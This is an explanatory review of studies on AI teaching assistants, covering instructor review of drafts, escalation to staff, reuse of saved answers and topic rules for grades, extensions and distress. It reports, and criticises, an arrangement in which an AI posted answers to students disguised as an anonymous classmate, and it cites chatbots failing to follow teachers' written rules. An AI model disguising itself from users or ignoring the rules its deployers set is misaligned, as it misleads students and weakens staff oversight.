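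Picking the sources takes time, but it can help instructors notice outdated material. For example, an instructor who has to select last year's handout before AIDA can use it has a good chance of remembering that the late policy has changed. Only about a quarter of the requests for drafts named any sources, though.

*BoilerTAI* (Sinha, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) describes a more automatic system at Purdue University, which regularly looked for unanswered forum posts and drafted replies with GPT-4. A teaching assistant could approve a draft, edit it, or request another version, such as one with less detail or no code. One teaching assistant in each of four programming courses used the software in spring 2024.

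Three of the four somewhat agreed that it had made them more efficient, and all four somewhat agreed that their answers had improved. But two reported having to correct or significantly alter the drafts about half the time, and one reported doing so most of the time. That seems to be heavier editing than in Auckland. Drafts may be worse when nobody selects the questions, which would explain the difference, but four people's recollections are too little evidence to be sure.

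One of the four explained that answering used to mean working out the answer, phrasing it for the student and checking it, and now only the checking took much thought. That is a relief, but working out an answer independently is also one of the best ways to discover that a draft is wrong.

### Answers from "Anonymous Kangaroo"

AIDA could publish an answer under the instructor's name or as if an anonymous student had written it. The instructor included the command for the second option in about three-quarters of the requests for drafts. The forum software then gave AIDA a name like "Anonymous Kangaroo", as it does for other anonymous participants.

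*Oversight in Action* gives several reasons for this. The researchers hoped that students would explore ideas more freely with someone who seemed to be a classmate, and they mention a common complaint that bots lack human intelligence and emotion. When one student couldn't connect to GitHub, a site for storing code, the instructor posted the answer anonymously, hoping that what looked like help from a classmate would encourage others to help too. Students knew that the forum included an AI module, but not which posts came from it, and the university's ethics committee had approved the arrangement.

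Students replied to the supposed classmate with follow-up questions. The instructor sometimes wrote the answers, generating another anonymous AIDA post and replacing its text with their own.

The objection to posting approved AI answers under a student pseudonym is that it misleads students about whom they are talking to and how far they can rely on the answer. An answer approved by an instructor is among the most reliable on the forum, but under a name like Anonymous Kangaroo it looks like another beginner's guess. If the answer is about an extension, the student can't reasonably hold the course to it. Students who know that an AI is posting somewhere on the forum may also start to wonder whether each anonymous classmate is real, which could make it harder to build a community.

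The case for anonymity depends on whether it increases participation, but the study didn't compare participation with and without anonymous posts. Anonymity therefore deceives students for an unproven benefit. An openly labeled assistant could be just as friendly, and the instructor could ask students to help each other.

Purdue's arrangement was also secret, but milder because a real person took responsibility for each answer. Approved drafts appeared under the teaching assistant's own name, and neither the students nor the other teaching assistants knew about the software. Sinha and colleagues conclude that students received these answers no differently from human ones. However, they deliberately didn't survey students, so their evidence is the impressions of the same four teaching assistants.

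### Answers that appear first and get reviewed later

If an instructor must approve an answer before it is released, the student has to wait. In autumn 2025, EPFL's calculus forum avoided this wait by posting the AI's labeled answers before the instructor reviewed them. The instructor then reviewed every answer, typically within 24 hours, so the forum didn't need a rule for deciding which ones to hand over.

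By November 25, 154 students had asked 569 questions. Barghorn and colleagues report what the instructor did with the answers. The numbers in the last column are based on the assumption that each question received one AI answer.

| Instructor's action | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% | 150 |
| Endorsed after editing | 1.4% | 8 |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% | 157 |
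| Deleted | 44.7% | 254 |

The instructor rarely edited an answer, because repairing one often took more effort than adding a comment or starting again. Comments typically clarified an assumption or gave another way to reason about the problem.

Most deletions were for poor fit with the student's question rather than factual error. An unnecessarily advanced explanation wastes a student's time and may discourage them, but it does less harm than learning a false theorem.

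Some answers were probably still incorrect. In the earlier test on 150 questions, instructors rated about 13% of the model's answers incorrect. The same rate among the 569 live questions would mean roughly 70 incorrect answers, although the developers changed the system during the term and the live questions may have been easier or harder. The instructors also warned that the model's errors were usually subtle and that students working alone might miss them.

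Barghorn and colleagues don't report how many of the 254 deleted answers students had opened before the instructor removed them, how long each stayed up, or whether the students who asked found out about the deletion. Questions peaked just before homework and quiz deadlines, when students are least able to wait a day for an instructor's decision. The whole class could also see the forum, so other students could have read the same answers.

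Barghorn and colleagues argue that the system poses no potential risk to students, because they end up with an answer the instructor has either verified or written. That is true of the forum a day later, but the review can't protect a student who has already used an unreviewed answer in homework due that night.

For the student who asked the question, a visible correction is better than a deletion. If the answer is gone when they come back, they may not know what was wrong with it, or may think they misremember where it was. Deletion is better for students who arrive later, since they never see the bad answer. A course could serve both groups by deleting the answer and sending the student who asked a short message explaining why.

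### How far students trusted the answers

Barghorn and colleagues surveyed the class and analyzed responses from 105 students who had asked at least one question about the course content. Of these, 39% trusted the model enough to use its answers without always checking them, 31.5% didn't, and the rest were neutral. The researchers caution that students may exaggerate how carefully they check, so the true share who rely on unchecked answers could be higher.

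Students were also happier with the answers than the instructor was. In the survey, 61% said the answers matched their questions well and another 20% said they matched perfectly, but the instructor deleted nearly half of the answers, mostly because they didn't suit the student. Perhaps students mainly remembered the answers that stayed up. It is also hard for students to tell that an explanation misses the point when they are still learning the material.

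Much of the trust seems to have depended on the instructor's review. Among the 54 students who wrote comments, about 30% liked getting a quick answer followed by the instructor's confirmation. An endorsement is a sensible reason to trust an answer, but there is none in the first few hours, when a student may be relying on a check that hasn't happened yet. One student wrote that because the model used only the course website, "it never produces answers out of nowhere." This overstated the reliability of a small language model that instructors had found wrong on about one question in eight.

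The label "AI answer" on each new answer shows students only who wrote it. A more specific label could also show whether the instructor has checked it, reading "The instructor has not checked this yet" at first and "The instructor has approved this" after approval.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Instructor review protects students only from the errors the instructor notices. If 10 of 100 draft answers contain errors and the instructor catches six, the other four reach students with the instructor's approval.

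Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback*, tested AI help in a graded programming lab at IIT Kanpur in India. The 185 students had three hours to solve two problems and could click a button for help. On the first problem, an AI based on GPT-4 helped them directly. On the second, human teaching assistants helped them. Some assistants worked alone, and others received AI drafts that they could approve, change or delete.

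About 9% of the AI's feedback contained hallucinations (invented and misleading claims). The teaching assistants never deleted any of it, and only one of them edited any. They did more than approve it, adding their own comments to about 83% of the responses. But a correct comment beneath a false one helps only if the student can tell which to believe, and the students in this study often couldn't recognize false feedback.

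Ahmed and colleagues conclude that some teaching assistants were complacent and relied too much on the AI. That is probably right, but the evidence on missed errors is thin. Teaching assistants used drafts for only 22 requests. With a 9% hallucination rate, about two of those drafts would have contained a hallucination, which is too few to establish how often teaching assistants miss errors.

The difference in length is more persuasive. AI feedback averaged 129 words for each faulty program, while teaching assistants working alone averaged 13. People who would have written one sentence left whole paragraphs of the draft in place, which suggests that they let it determine what an answer should contain. Some of the extra text was useful, since experts rated the feedback from teaching assistants with ordinary AI drafts as more accurate and helpful than feedback from those working alone. Drafts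 can improve answers on average even when reviewers miss a few serious errors in them.

A much larger set of reviewed drafts comes from a UK trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online mathematics platform. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, a tutor opened a chat. In some chats, the tutor wrote every message. In others, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted each message, and the tutor revised it until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

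LearnLM wrote 3,617 drafts, and tutors approved 74.4% of them unchanged. Pacing was the most common reason for changing the rest, at 44.3% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer, which frustrated students. Another 33.6% of edits clarified facts or context, and 19.5% adjusted the tone, often by removing an emoji.

The report counts only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. In one, LearnLM referred to three numbers when there were two. But the tutors looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count leaves out any false message they approved without noticing among the other 2,691. The 0.1% therefore covers only the errors that tutors caught. The true rate may well be nearly as low, since the platform gave the model the problem, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake, but the trial can't show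 what share of errors the tutors stopped.

After supervised chats, students got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after chats with a tutor alone, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real difference.

The three groups of reviewers treated AI text very differently:

| | Text under review | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
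| LearnLM and Eedi | 3,617 chat messages | Approved 74.4% unchanged |
| EPFL | 569 forum answers | Endorsed 26.3% unchanged, deleted 44.7% |
| IIT Kanpur | Drafts for 22 help requests | Deleted nothing, though one person edited |

Better drafts probably explain some of the gap between the first two rows, because EPFL used a small model on open-ended questions, but they can't explain why the Kanpur teaching assistants deleted nothing. EPFL's reviewer had taught for more than 20 years, knew what the course required and had a day to decide. The Kanpur teaching assistants were helping students during a timed lab. Courses that assign review to their least experienced staff at the busiest times will probably get results closer to Kanpur's.

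Even a strict reviewer can miss errors, and Barghorn and colleagues don't report a second check of the answers that the EPFL instructor endorsed. A course could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, and stopping any that get approved from reaching students. If reviewers caught 15 of 20, the estimate would be 75%, but with so few drafts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

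Reviewers might also do better if they thought about the question before seeing the draft. In a preliminary study for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), five economics teaching assistants wrote their own comments on essays before comparing them with the AI's. The researchers chose this order to make the comparison fair, but it would also make reviewers less likely to adopt a draft's mistakes. However, reviewers would have to do all the work that the draft was supposed to save. Answering first may still be worthwhile for a small sample of questions, or for those where a mistake could lower a student's marks.

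### Whether drafts save staff time

Suppose it takes an instructor *W* minutes to write an answer and *R* minutes to check a draft, and that a share *u* of the drafts are so unsuitable that the instructor has to start again. Using drafts takes *R* + *uW* minutes per question on average, which saves time only if

*R* < (1 − *u*)*W*.

At EPFL's deletion rate of 44.7%, drafts save time only if checking one takes less than about 55% of the time needed to write an answer. If writing takes four minutes, the instructor has just over two minutes to read the question and the draft and decide. The actual limit is lower, because this estimate ignores the time the instructor spent writing comments on answers that stayed up.

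Careful checking can take longer than that. When the EPFL instructor was choosing a model, rating 40 answers took about three and a half hours, or just over five minutes each. Rating an answer is slower than deciding whether to delete it, so the live reviews were probably quicker. At five minutes each, though, the average of 8.65 questions a day would take about 45 minutes, and the 27 questions on the busiest day more than two hours.

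The instructor also had to write something for about 74% of questions. This figure combines the deleted, edited and supplemented answers, and assumes that the instructor replaced each deleted answer. Barghorn and colleagues present the system as a way to reduce staff workload, but they don't report how much time it saved. The gain was clearer for students, 69.5% of whom agreed that immediate answers saved them time.

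The formula also explains why drafts are a poor fit for short answers. If a student asks whether the project is due on Friday, an instructor can type "yes" in less time than it takes to read a paragraph confirming it.

Staff who used drafts mostly felt that the drafts helped, including the Auckland instructor and three of Purdue's four teaching assistants. But in Kanpur, teaching assistants took significantly longer with Socratic drafts, which guide the student with questions, than when they worked alone. Ordinary drafts made no significant difference to the time they took. Socratic drafts probably take more effort to check because the reviewer has to work out what answer each question is leading to.

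The best measurements come from homework feedback. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a Princeton machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. After a teaching assistant graded an answer, software showed them a draft of written feedback for a random selection of answers. They could use the draft, change it or give no feedback.

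With drafts, teaching assistants gave feedback 10.8 percentage points more often, and the feedback was longer. When they did give feedback, they were no faster than without a draft. Total time in the feedback stage rose by about 10.5 seconds per answer. Students found the feedback about as useful with drafts as without them.

Forum questions are different because someone usually has to answer them, but the result may still apply to those that staff tend to skip. If drafts lead instructors to answer a vague question they would have ignored, students benefit even though no one saves time. Sustaining this benefit may take effort, however, because the Princeton teaching assistants used the drafts less as the semester went on. They also gave less feedback overall, although they still gave more with drafts than without.

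Drafts may save more time when one person handles several conversations at once. In the LearnLM trial, 14 of the 17 tutors chose support for helping multiple students at once as LearnLM's most useful feature. The trial couldn't measure efficiency because tutors switched between supervising LearnLM and writing their own messages within the same hour, so the researchers later ran an informal simulation. Six tutors worked normally while six others played students, starting a new chat every minute until the working tutors couldn't cope.

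Supervised chats took longer on average, 5.1 minutes compared with 3.9, but tutors could manage 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. From these figures, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* estimates that supervision raises a tutor's output by about 16%, from 35.4 to 41.2 chats an hour, and lowers the cost of each chat from £1.00 to £0.86.

That estimate assumes that tutors could sustain the pace that had just overloaded them, and it doesn't account for how well they were checking by then. A supervised chat in the trial had about eight turns. If each turn needed a draft, a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would have about 11 seconds per draft. That is probably enough time to check a one-line algebra hint, but not to find out whether the late policy has changed since last year.

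## What happens after a question is escalated

A question is escalated when either the student or the software passes it to an instructor after the AI has handled it. The best record of what happens next comes from Phung and colleagues' test of their hint tool in an online master's course at the University of Michigan. The four-week course taught Python for data science to 82 students. GPT-4o wrote the hints, and one member of the three-person teaching team answered the escalated questions as part of the job.

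### What the instructor receives

A student could ask for a hint about planning, debugging or improving a program and add a comment about the problem. The student then rated the hint. Students who rated it "unhelpful" could escalate, with a notice that the reply might take up to 24 hours.

The instructor saw the request on a single page with the student's code, the original comment, the AI's hint and any note the student had added. The developers left out the student's name to make students less afraid of being judged.

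The note can be the most useful part. One student had to find the three airlines with the most flights and the lowest percentage of delays. The AI suggested creating a ranking column for each and then sorting by both. The student's note explained that the columns existed but that the sorting was the problem. Without the note, the instructor might have repeated the AI's advice. Instead, the instructor explained how to sort by several columns and linked to an example. (The reply named the wrong function. In pandas, the code library involved, the options it described belong to `sort_values`, not `groupby`, though the linked example may have made that clear.)

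The tool also helped by attaching the code and the hint automatically, since students often leave out information an instructor needs. *Too long to wait and not much to do*, by Gao, Lynch and Heckman, cites earlier research on an office-hours queue where most requests gave too little detail about the problem.

For the student who was ill, the assistant could send the instructor the question, its own answer and the passage it based that answer on. If the passage came from last year's syllabus, the instructor could give the student the correct answer and then remove the old file.

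### Who gets the request

The Michigan software emailed the instructor about each new request. In HelpMe, a support system at the University of British Columbia (UBC), any of the course staff can reply. According to UBC's *Welcome to HelpMe*, a student first gets a chatbot's answer and can then click a button that notifies the staff. Notifying several people is safer than relying on one, who may be unavailable, but someone still has to be responsible for requests that nobody answers.

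The software can also start the escalation. Georgia State University used a text-message chatbot called Pounce to guide new students through the steps between admission and enrollment. Page and Gehlbach tested it in a field experiment, reported in *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road*. When Pounce couldn't handle a message, it emailed the message to the staff, so the student didn't need to notice the failure or do anything about it. Best Practice AI's *Georgia State University improved on time enrolment by 3.3 percentage points* quotes the researchers' finding that this happened to 13.5% of students.

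At the other extreme, nobody gets a notification. *Kwame 2.0* (Boateng, Boateng and Kumbol, 2026) describes an AI teaching assistant that answers every question on the forum of a coding course for learners across Africa. Two human facilitators and the other students can add their own answers, but there is no formal hand-over when the AI gets one wrong.

Between October and December 2025, students asked 490 questions that needed an answer, and the AI failed to answer 114 of them correctly, mostly because the course material lacked the information. Another student or a facilitator later answered 44 of these (38.6%) correctly. The other 70 never got a correct answer on the forum.

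Human help raised the share of questions with a correct answer from 76.7% to 85.7%. Boateng and colleagues conclude that it effectively made up for the AI's mistakes, but it left most of them uncorrected. Some of those 70 students may have found help elsewhere, since even the AI's incorrect answers often told them to contact an instructor. People may also have skipped these questions because they already had an answer. If so, a wrong answer on a forum is worse than no answer, because it misleads the student and makes the question look answered.

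### How long students wait

In Michigan, the instructor's reply took 13.5 hours on average and more than a day in one case, while an AI hint took about 20 seconds.

Once the instructor opened a request, the reply took only 17.8 minutes on average. About 98% of the wait came before anyone looked at the question, mostly while the instructor was offline. Giving the instructor an AI draft could have shortened the average wait by at most 18 minutes. Phung and colleagues suggest more promising changes, such as using instructors in different time zones or asking students who have finished the assignment to help. They also suggest showing students whether an instructor is online, which wouldn't speed up the reply but would help students decide whether to wait.

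While waiting for a reply, students kept coding in all 16 cases, usually within the first hour. In 12 cases they watched lecture videos, and in about half they asked for more AI hints. They solved only four of the 16 problems before the reply came. The study doesn't report how many they solved afterwards, so it can't show how much the replies helped.

When the reply arrived, the software emailed the student and displayed the text beneath the hint buttons, where it stayed for later reference. The instructor wasn't sure whether there was any way to continue the conversation, and wanted to know whether the replies had helped. Feedback on whether replies helped would be worth adding, as would a way to follow up, so that a student who doesn't understand a reply after waiting 13 hours doesn't have to start again.

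Live help can be faster, but it also has queues. In *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020), a student recalls waiting two to three hours at office hours and still not getting help. *Implementation of Split Deadlines in a Large CS1 Course* (2026) notes that students in Harvard's introductory course can wait more than an hour for help as deadlines approach, and reports the same rush before deadlines in the course it studies.

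Gao, Lynch and Heckman studied how long students wait for help before cancelling their requests, using data from the online office hours of a programming course with 303 students in autumn 2020. Going by the study's totals, students cancelled about 30% of requests. Half of the cancelled requests lasted less than 49 minutes, so students cancelled roughly 15% of all requests within that time. The 49-minute figure therefore doesn't show that most students cancel within an hour, although Phung and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

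A course also can't apply the 49 minutes directly to escalated questions. A student in a live queue has to stay available, but one who has escalated a question can log off and go to bed. The wait therefore does less harm, unless the assignment is due in the morning.

### Which question comes first

The Michigan tool showed the instructor the oldest unanswered request first. This seems fair, but it favors students who ask often.

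Gao, Silva de Oliveira and colleagues, in *Who Should I Help Next?*, simulated an office-hours queue using data from the same 303-student course, where about half of each day's requests came from students who had already asked something that day. They compared taking the oldest request first with giving priority to anyone who hadn't yet had help that day:

| | Oldest request first | Students not yet helped first |
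|---|---|---|
| Busy day: students who got help | 54% | 65% |
| Busy day: average wait | 81.0 minutes | 76.6 minutes |
| Normal day: students who got help | 70% | 82% |
| Normal day: average wait | 50.6 minutes | 48.2 minutes |

The number of students who got help differed between the two rules by more than chance would explain, but the differences in waiting time were small enough to be chance. The staff resolved about the same number of requests under either rule, so the gain came from spreading their help over more students. On quiet days, the order made no difference.

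The Michigan instructor had only 16 escalations in four weeks and hardly needed a better rule for ordering them. A large course might need one on the night before a deadline, because neither rule accounts for when the work is due. The assistant often has the due date, so it could put a question about a project due tonight ahead of an older question about one due next week.

### How good the replies were

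One of the researchers, with extensive experience teaching Python, assessed the instructor's 16 replies. To count as high quality, a reply had to be correct, give enough information, address the student's main problem and be clear. Only seven (44%) met all four criteria.

The replies were worst when the AI had also been wrong. The table covers every hint rated unhelpful by the nine students who escalated. The figure of 13 incorrect hints is derived from the reported 54% escalation rate for incorrect hints.

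| What was wrong with the AI's hint | Hints | Escalated | Instructor replies that met all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly or fully incorrect | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Something else | 33 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 46 | 16 | 7 |

Six of the seven replies that followed an incorrect hint were inadequate. Some of the six may have been correct, since a reply also counted as inadequate if it left the student needing more information.

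Students escalated only 16 of 673 hint requests, probably the hard ones, so the instructor's results on those 16 don't show that the instructor would answer most questions poorly. If an instructor gave good answers to 95% of ordinary questions and 44% of questions like these 16, they would still do well on about 94% of all 673 requests. The AI and the students deal with the easy questions first, and this selection effect makes the questions that reach an instructor harder than average. A course that allows for instructor error in setting its threshold should therefore measure that error on escalated questions, where it is probably much higher than in the instructor's everyday work.

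Selection may be only part of the explanation. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* used a random sample of a semester's questions, after removing unsuitable ones, so its questions were not unusually hard. About 35% of the educators' replies still scored below 3 out of 5. An AI scored each reply by how many of one expert's teaching points it covered, so a short reply could lose marks even if it was all the student needed. Still, the scores suggest that busy educators often give incomplete answers to ordinary questions too.

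The AI's incorrect hint was on the instructor's screen and might also have misled the instructor. Phung and colleagues argue that their design avoids the complacency that can set in when staff review AI drafts, because the instructor knows that the hint was unhelpful. But the student might have found the hint too vague, so the instructor wouldn't necessarily know that it was false. The study can't separate the effect of a misleading hint from the effect of a hard problem, but a later trial could do so by hiding the hint from the instructor in half of the cases.

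The evidence has other limits. With only 16 replies, the true share of good ones could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. One instructor wrote all the replies, and one person graded them. The study also didn't measure whether the system affected what students learned. Its suggestions are still sensible, especially that instructors should correct the student's code before writing a reply, because an instructor who gets the program to work has at least found the bug.

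### Why students rarely escalate

Students escalated 16 (11%) of the 146 hints they rated unhelpful, and nine students made all 16 requests. Those nine rated 46 hints unhelpful in total, and the other 100 unhelpful hints went to students who never escalated one.

The most obvious reason not to escalate is the delay. A student who expects to wait up to a day may prefer to ask the AI again, search online or keep trying. Phung and colleagues think the delay probably contributed, but they didn't ask students why they hadn't escalated. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) offers a little support, quoting an interview with a mathematics student who preferred an AI tutor to office hours, where "you have to wait a long time to ask again." One student's preference doesn't show that faster replies would increase escalations, but a course could easily test this by staffing the queue on some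 evenings and not others.

Effort is a weaker explanation in Michigan, where students escalated a question with a click and an optional note. Effort may matter more where an assistant only tells students to email someone. None of these studies compared an easy way to escalate with a harder one.

Embarrassment probably stops some students from asking a person. In the large South Korean programming course, Kweon and colleagues found that opinions of the AI assistant improved most among both frequent users and students hesitant to approach instructors. But escalations at Michigan were rare even though they were anonymous, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the main reason for their rarity.

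Many students may have solved the problem. Most of the Michigan students eventually got full marks on every assignment, which they could submit repeatedly. In the random sample of programming questions, 36 of 170 had no reply from an educator because the student had solved the problem or no longer needed an answer. Low escalation may therefore be partly good news, but it could also mean that students gave up, and the 11% figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

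Students may also fail to notice that the AI is wrong. This could explain why they didn't rate some bad hints unhelpful, but not why they didn't escalate the hints they had rated unhelpful. *Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar Michigan course, where students rated 139 hints and two experts later rated the same ones. The experts considered 34 of the hints low quality, but students had rated 11 of those helpful.

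That is the best evidence for any of these reasons, but it's only partial. Most of the 11 hints were partly incorrect, and students may have used the correct part to fix their code, which would make "helpful" a fair rating.

The same study found a larger mismatch in the other direction. Students rated 60 hints unhelpful, but the experts considered 37 of those high quality. In ten of the 37 cases, the student seems to have wanted more detailed help than the hint was meant to give. In eight, the hint addressed a real bug but not the one the student was worried about. Automatically escalating every "unhelpful" rating would catch some errors but also send instructors many sound hints. Asking the student what is still unclear and letting the AI try once more would probably deal with some of these cases faster.

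### Saving the answer for next time

An instructor's reply can help more than one student if the AI can use it later. Phung and colleagues do not describe the Michigan tool reusing instructors' replies, but several other systems reuse them.

CertiQA, from the University of Hong Kong, is the most fully described. Wei, Lee and colleagues, in *Trustable and Continuous-Improving Question Answering System for Teaching and Learning*, tested it in an engineering project course with 78 students:

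1. The AI searches a collection of course documents and answers that the instructor has checked. If it finds something relevant, its reply carries a citation, which the developers treat as a certificate that students can trust the reply.
2. A student who doubts a reply, typically one without a citation, can forward it to the instructor along with the question.
3. The instructor confirms the reply or corrects it.
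4. Each week, the staff add the corrected answers to the collection, so that the AI can use and cite them when a similar question comes up.

Students received 443 AI replies in their group channels, and 65 of them (about 15%) had citations. Wei and colleagues checked all 65 and found them correct. They call the method flawless, but 65 correct replies are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%. The other 378 replies had no citations, and the researchers don't report how many were wrong or how many were forwarded by students.

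That missing number also makes it hard to judge how much work the system saved. The two instructors received 37 emailed questions from 54 students in the semester before CertiQA, and seven from 78 students in the semester with it, a drop of 87% per student. But the count of seven leaves out the questions that students forwarded through CertiQA, so some of the work may just have moved there from email. The staff also spent several weeks preparing the collection before the course began.

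Other systems work similarly. *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (Lian, 2025) describes a system that adds instructors' corrections to the material the AI searches. HelpMe saves answers automatically as staff help students. Lawrence reports in *HelpMe* that these saved answers made the chatbot's replies 24.5% more factually correct than course documents alone did. It's unclear whether this is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points, but either would be large. Starting from 60% correct, for example, the result would be about 75% in the first case and 84.5% in the second.

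When a tool saves answers for reuse, it can save mistakes too. If the Michigan tool had stored every reply, more than half of its new entries would have fallen short of the researchers' standard. An answer based on a false entry would also pass a support check, as one based on an old syllabus does. HelpMe can repeat mistakes that no instructor has seen, because the chatbot gives the same response when a question comes up again. A guide from UBC (2025) describes this behavior and advises staff to review past answers, edit them and mark them "Verified."

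Some correct replies shouldn't go into the collection either. Suppose the instructor tells the student who was ill, "Yes, you can have two more days." If the software saves that reply unchanged, it may promise the same extension to the next student who asks about late work, even if that student wasn't ill. The instructor would need to save the general rule instead, such as "Students with a medical certificate can ask for up to 24 extra hours," and leave out the exception and anything about the student's health.

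For this reason, letting a person decide what to save seems better than saving everything. At Georgia State, a counselor who answered an escalated question could add the answer to Pounce if it would help a larger group of students, according to eCampus News' *Here's how to boost enrollment with chatbots*. The collection still grew from about 250 answers to more than 1,000 during the experiment.

A saved rule can also go out of date, and by then everyone may have forgotten that the AI has a copy. If each saved answer about deadlines or grading expired at the end of term, an instructor would have to confirm it before the AI could give it to the next class.

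## Questions that go to a person whatever the confidence

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is right, but some students need a decision instead. Suppose an up-to-date syllabus lets students with a medical certificate ask for up to 24 extra hours. The assistant could quote that rule with complete and justified confidence to a student who was ill, but the student wouldn't have an extension until a person looked at the certificate and granted one.

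The deferral rule can include a loss *a* for when the software handles a question that a person should have handled, even if its answer is correct. The expected loss from answering is then (1 − *p*)*w* + *a*, while the loss from deferring is still *d*. If *a* is larger than *d*, deferring is better even when *p* is 100%. No confidence threshold is high enough for these questions, so they need a topic rule instead.

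### Grades, extensions, accommodations and cheating

Most of these subjects involve both information and a decision. The syllabus usually explains how to appeal a grade, but a student who writes "Question 4 deserved two more points" is asking someone to reread the work and perhaps change the grade. The assistant may be right that the grader missed a line, but telling the student so creates an expectation that only an instructor can meet.

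Extensions often depend on private facts, such as how ill the student was or whether a teammate is also affected. Disability accommodations do too. The 2019 version of Jill Watson could answer questions about the accommodation policy in the syllabus, but the syllabus doesn't include what each student has arranged with the disability office. Students also shouldn't have to explain a diagnosis on a forum that the whole class reads, so the hand-over needs to be private.

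A student may report a classmate for suspected cheating, deny an accusation, or ask whether sharing code broke the rules. The assistant can quote the collaboration policy. If it adds that the sharing was fine, the student may rely on that at a hearing, and if it calls the sharing cheating, it has judged the case after hearing only one side. The conversation may also become evidence, so students should know before they type who can read it.

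The assistant can still reply to these questions. It can immediately tell the student who was ill about the 24-hour rule and forward the request in the same reply, as long as it makes clear that nobody has approved anything yet.

### What academic advisors would hand over

Academic advisors, who help students choose courses and finish their degrees, also deal with rules and personal circumstances. In *AdvisorX*, Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested which questions advisors would leave to software. Their prototype asks the student for missing details, searches university documents and drafts a reply. An advisor sees the draft with a one-line summary, the sources and a note about anything missing, and the reply reaches the student only when the advisor sends it.

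Eight advisors from one US computer science department tried it on four preset questions. They rated their willingness to let the software handle each one, from 1 to 5:

| Type of question | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| The documents answer it directly | 4.12 |
| The documents contain no answer | 3.88 |
| The answer depends on the student's own record | 3.62 |
| The student may fail a course, and the answer has to be pieced together | 2.88 |

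Most of the advisors thought the draft reply to the failing student was accurate, but they still preferred to reply themselves. One found its tone too "flat" and wanted more urgency. Another wanted to ask what had gone wrong during the semester before presenting any rules. The advisors were more willing to delegate the question that the software couldn't answer. A system that deferred to a person only when its confidence was low would instead pass on that question and reply to the failing student itself.

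The study can't show how much of the reluctance came from the seriousness of the situation, because the question about it was also the most complicated. One advisor was reluctant partly because of complexity, saying that if a reply needs "multiple bullet points," the student should be talking to an advisor. The study had eight participants and no real students, so the averages are only a rough guide.

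One advisor objected that if every response needed verification, "it didn't help me at all." Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest letting software answer routine factual questions without review, so advisors can focus on the cases they would want to handle themselves. They cite a study that classified 40% of frequently asked advising questions as informational and answerable from university resources. They also describe ARGObot, an advising chatbot that emails an advisor to arrange an appointment when a student asks for a person. Offering that option is a sensible minimum, but a student who is failing may never use it.

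### The pregnancy case

A topic rule needs a list of topics, but a list built from past messages, the obvious source, can miss some. *Jill Watson Doesn't Care if You're Pregnant* (Eicher, Polepeddi and Goel, 2017) describes how Georgia Tech's developers discovered this.

Students in the artificial intelligence course introduce themselves on the forum at the start of term, and the teaching team replies to each of them individually. The developers enabled Jill Watson to reply too, basing its responses on the kinds of introductions posted in earlier semesters. When they reviewed their work, they realized that the software could respond to "will be father for the first time" but not specifically to "I'm pregnant."

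The developers traced the gap to the students who had supplied the examples. Fewer than 14% of students in the online program identified as women, so the developers thought it reasonable to expect far more fathers than mothers. They added that a history of discrimination in technical fields may make women more hesitant to mention a pregnancy.

The paper's title makes the event sound worse than it was. The developers found the problem by examining the software, and they don't describe any case in which it ignored a pregnant student. They also had no solid data on how much such an omission would affect students. Their example was an introduction that contained no request.

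Eicher and colleagues asked, for future designs, whether different groups might express the same need in different ways, so that one group gets automated help more easily. They also asked how it feels to use a system that responds to the majority's concerns but overlooks similar ones from a minority. They concluded that Jill Watson was biased toward the majority and might underserve minorities. They also concluded that the people working alongside it were invaluable because they could handle the uncommon cases.

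This works if people can see which messages the software has missed. A student who mentions a pregnancy in week one may need an extension in week ten, so a missed message could deprive the student of more than a friendly greeting. A list of sensitive topics drawn from old forum posts could also miss some, such as bereavement, if no student has ever mentioned them there. Asking the disability office and the counseling service what students bring to them would probably produce a better list.

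### How a topic rule works

A topic rule can work in three steps:

1. The software labels every topic in the message. "I've been in the hospital, and what does Project 2 ask for?" contains two.
2. It compares the labels with a list that the staff have written, such as grade changes, extensions, accommodations, cheating and distress.
3. If a label is on the list, the software forwards that part of the message or refers the student to the right office, and answers the rest as usual.

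The list can set a different route for each topic. It makes sense to forward a grade dispute to the instructor, who needs the details anyway. For an accommodation request, it may be better to refer the student to the disability office, because the student then decides what to disclose and to whom.

A simpler approach is to skip the separate labeling step and write the rule into the model's instructions, for example, "Send all questions about grades to the instructor." But models don't always follow such rules. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 middle school teachers set up their own chatbots, using models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The chatbots' behavior matched the teachers' written rules in 70.4% of cases. Many of those rules described how to teach, and a plain instruction about grades may be easier to follow. Even so, an instruction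 alone is not reliable enough to catch a message about self-harm.

A separate classifier can also make mistakes. The check for distress should come before any check for relevance. AdvisorX filters out off-topic messages early so that advisors don't have to review drafts for them. A filter like this could remove a message such as "I don't see the point of any of this anymore" because it has nothing to do with degree requirements, even though an advisor would urgently want to see it.

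### Why most distress alarms are false

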